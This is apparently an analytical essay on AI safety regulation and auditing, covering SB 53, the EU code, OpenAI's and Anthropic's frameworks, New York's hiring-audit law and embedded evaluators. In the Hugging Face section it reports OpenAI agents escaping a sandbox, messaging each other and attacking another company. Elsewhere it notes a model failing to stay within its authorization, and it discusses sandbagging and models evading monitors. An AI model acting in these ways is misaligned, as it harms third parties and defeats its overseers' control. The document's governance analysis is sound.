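| Liability makes wording vaguer | A vague promise is hard to break | Firm commitments that turn into "may" and "as appropriate" once they are enforceable | Commitments that become more specific |
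| Reviews rarely change decisions | A review can reassure people without ever stopping anything | Releases that go ahead as planned after nearly every review | Reviews that regularly delay, restrict or cancel releases |

The laws mostly support the prediction about processes. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, but sets none of its own. The EU code requires almost exactly what Power meant by the control of control. Companies must make somebody responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

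The Commission's power to evaluate a model itself is an exception, though the Commission has had it for only four months. If the Commission uses the power often and restricts models because of what it finds, the prediction will fail in Europe.

### Risks that are hard to count

OpenAI revised its voluntary rules for severe risks in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). To qualify for tracking, a risk had to be "measurable" and meet other criteria. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself qualified. Deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards did not, so OpenAI put them in a research category until it had better ways to assess them. It moved persuasion out of the framework.

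The theory predicts this drift, but there is also an innocent explanation. A company can't enforce a threshold if its staff can't tell when a model has crossed it. That explanation would be less convincing if the hard cases stayed in the research category while models improved.

The EU code pushed OpenAI in the other direction by naming loss of control and harmful manipulation as risks that companies must address. Both therefore appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the new laws. But the law could not supply a way to measure these risks, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It says the same of its risk levels for loss of control, apart from self-improvement.

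OpenAI has since proposed tying safeguards to a number. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the thresholds on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the word, or part of a word, that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ positions

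$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower score. The score is precise, but it measures how well a model predicts, not how it will behave. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code.

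Yet under the same proposal, the main test of safeguards at the first threshold would be whether people can monitor the models, which is much harder to quantify. The evidence for drift is therefore mixed. It would be stronger if companies enforced the perplexity thresholds but left the standard for monitoring to each developer's judgement.

### What New York employers published

New York City's Local Law 144 is older than the AI safety laws, so researchers have been able to study compliance with it. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

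The count can't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in a decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. The 18 employers that had published an audit would be 5% of those covered if all 391 used such tools, 23% if only 78 did, and 100% if only those 18 did. Wright and colleagues therefore coined the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders can't tell whether a document is missing because someone broke the law or because the law never required it.

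Some employers may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so publishing this figure would help anyone who wanted to sue the company. In this case, liability would lead companies to withhold the audit instead of wording it vaguely.

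Better evidence of weak inspection came in December 2025, when New York State's comptroller reported on the city's enforcement of the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The comptroller's auditors rechecked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, much as rechecking in Gujarat had revealed what the first check missed.

Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but not necessarily fairer hiring. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination still apply. This example follows from the law's text, so it illustrates the gap between compliance and the law's goal but doesn't show what enforcement would achieve. The prediction is untested for AI safety because the Commission's powers are new and the laws in New York and Illinois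 are not yet fully in effect.

SB 53 identifies the developers of the most powerful models by computing power and revenue, so they have less freedom to decide whether the law covers them. They can still influence which of their activities are covered. For example, OpenAI's governance framework applies to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

### OpenAI's framework and the Hugging Face attack

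OpenAI (2026) published that framework on 28 May. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI had written in the framework that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." A sandbox is a closed computing environment, and restricted egress means limits on outgoing network traffic. The statement may have been true on the day of the attack. OpenAI did have a sandbox, but it failed to contain the agents.

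To establish policy–practice decoupling, investigators would need to show that staff had neglected the restrictions they were supposed to apply. The incident looks more like means–ends decoupling, because OpenAI had described a control without giving evidence of its strength. It could also be an ordinary engineering failure, which can happen even at a company with excellent documents. An auditor who asked only whether the models ran in a sandbox would have received an accurate and reassuring answer.

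The sentence appeared in a table of security measures under "Insider threats", next to staff screening and training. Its placement suggests the writers were thinking mainly about people stealing a model, not about a model attacking somebody else. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework had a related gap. According to the company's 2025 summary of the rules, a model with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and only a "Critical" one also needed them during development.

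OpenAI's response produced much better evidence than the original sentence. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it should not rely on sandboxing alone and said that teams of its strongest models now continually try to break out. These exercises found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws before it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. It had paused training after another incident in September. It has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

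The attack therefore shows how little a regulator could have learned from OpenAI's framework about the strength of the sandbox, but it doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the framework.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026, it removed this pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

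Anthropic changed the document and so risked the discredit that Meyer and Rowan expected from admitting that a rule doesn't suit the work. A company that wanted only to appear cautious could have kept the pledge and ignored it when it applied. The new policy is a weaker promise and probably a more accurate account of what Anthropic would do.

The timing fits the prediction about liability, since SB 53 began making published frameworks enforceable the month before. But the reported reason was competition. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so the pledge may never have been enforceable in California.

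Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. It said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, InfoCom reports. Someone relying only on the written policy would not have expected the delay, because Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to slow down.

### Does liability make promises vaguer?

OpenAI's governance framework is a better test of the wording. The company wrote it to meet legal requirements, and its legal department oversees updates. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts and will adapt its safety measures to each model "as appropriate". An engineer could do almost anything without breaking these commitments.

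OpenAI makes firmer commitments to review the framework at least once a year, to publish the reasons for major changes within 30 days, and to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. These commitments are also the easiest to check. A reader can find out whether OpenAI published a change on time, but not whether its safety measures were appropriate.

OpenAI's voluntary 2025 framework was also vague. It promised safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but set no numerical threshold for what was sufficient. Vague language therefore predates SB 53, and may reflect scientific uncertainty as much as fear of a lawsuit.

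Companies have an incentive to be vague because precise promises are easier to break detectably. If a company makes ten precise promises and has an independent 5% chance of breaking each one, the chance that it breaks at least one is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. But a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies that face SB 53's main duties, since they all earn more than $500 million a year. Bad publicity is probably the greater threat, and it can also follow a broken voluntary promise. A fair test of whether enforceability makes documents vaguer would compare versions of the same document from before and after it became enforceable.

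### Tests that stopped a release

The prediction that reviews rarely change decisions has fared worst. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so the testing was not purely ceremonial.

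In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The two reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A threshold that OpenAI had written down in advance therefore seems to have affected a costly decision, even before the company was sure the model had reached it.

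The August and September pauses both followed incidents, so they may show that embarrassment changes decisions more reliably than review does. GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger counterexample because tests of the model itself led to OpenAI's decision, although the decision came in the same anxious months. In a quieter year, the same test result might have led only to a warning in the model's documentation.

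Outsiders also know about the releases a company cancels, but not about the objections its managers overrule. To find out whether reviews "rarely" change decisions, they would need to know how many reviews took place and how many ended in refusal. OpenAI's proposal could supply both numbers if the company published how many safety cases its managers considered and how many runs they vetoed.

### "Unvalidated risk-reduction rituals"

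Kroll and colleagues go further. They describe audits that focus on the model, and the accompanying documents, as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" that people carry out without considering how they lead to safe outcomes. In their view, safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and machines around a model, so a good test result for the model alone cannot establish safety.

One example is a model that helped American health providers choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past treatment to estimate how ill the patient was. Less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that using cost as the measure would cause it. An auditor who tested only how accurately the model predicted costs might have passed it.

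It is largely fair to call AI audits "unvalidated", because nobody has tested whether they reduce harm in the way that random inspections in California were used to test whether workplace inspections reduce injuries. "Ritual" is too strong in general, because some of these tests do affect what companies release. A test can also be informative even if nobody has measured how many dangerous models it misses.

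Kroll and colleagues still recommend that developers write assurance cases, because a company can use them to assign named people to challenge a claim. But they warn that experiments with an appointed devil's advocate found limited effects when the dissent wasn't authentic. A critic also needs independence, relevant information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Without these, the critic may provide only "the appearance of scrutiny". The advice is plausible, but much of it comes from studies of disasters, so it has the same sampling problem as much of the research on audits.

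### Standards boards and internal auditors

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose permanent bodies that would write rules for AI auditors and keep revising them. They argue mainly that AI changes too quickly for a fixed standard to stay current. ChatGPT, for example, moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then to a version that could handle images in less than a year. A respected board could also make it harder for a company to choose whichever standard suited it best.

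Some proponents of AI auditing want auditors to examine "the process, not just the product", partly because tampering with the training data can leave no visible trace in the finished model. This is a good reason to collect process evidence, but collecting it also creates the danger Power described, because board members will agree more easily on which records a company should keep than on whether its model has a hidden objective. A board could reduce that danger by giving auditors models with known faults and publishing how many of the faults they find.

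Manheim and colleagues think internal auditing is insufficient and "easily becomes safety-washing", meaning a show of safety. Gomez and colleagues are more hopeful because internal auditors report directly to the board, rather than to the managers whose work they check, and a company may show them secrets it wouldn't show an outsider.

Gomez and colleagues compare audits of a model, of the technical systems around it and of the company's governance. An audit of the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it costs the most, delays releases and goes out of date fastest. An audit of governance is cheaper, causes less delay and stays valid longer. A company that wanted the most assurance for the least trouble would therefore audit its governance rather than its models.

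For this reason they see advantages in combining all three. The July attack suggests that the technical systems deserve particular attention. An internal auditor who had asked engineers in June to attack OpenAI's sandbox might have found the weakness, whereas checking for a sandbox policy would only have confirmed that OpenAI had one.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the terms fall short of the promise.

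Apollo's team of six will spend four months assessing four claims: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests do not provoke them to do so, they have not tried to do so during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. These are among the hardest claims to support, and a company that wanted an easy audit would have chosen easier ones. Apollo will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, so it can collect property evidence.

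Access to people is more restricted. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. She said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

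The restriction matters because an engineer's doubts may never reach the records, as with the blocked nozzles. Employees may also be unsure what they can safely say. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising concerns. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals expose the risks of self-regulation. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, an employee who is equally unsure has a reason to say less to an assessor.

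OpenAI also chose its assessors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat once chose their auditors. The publication terms give Apollo some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.
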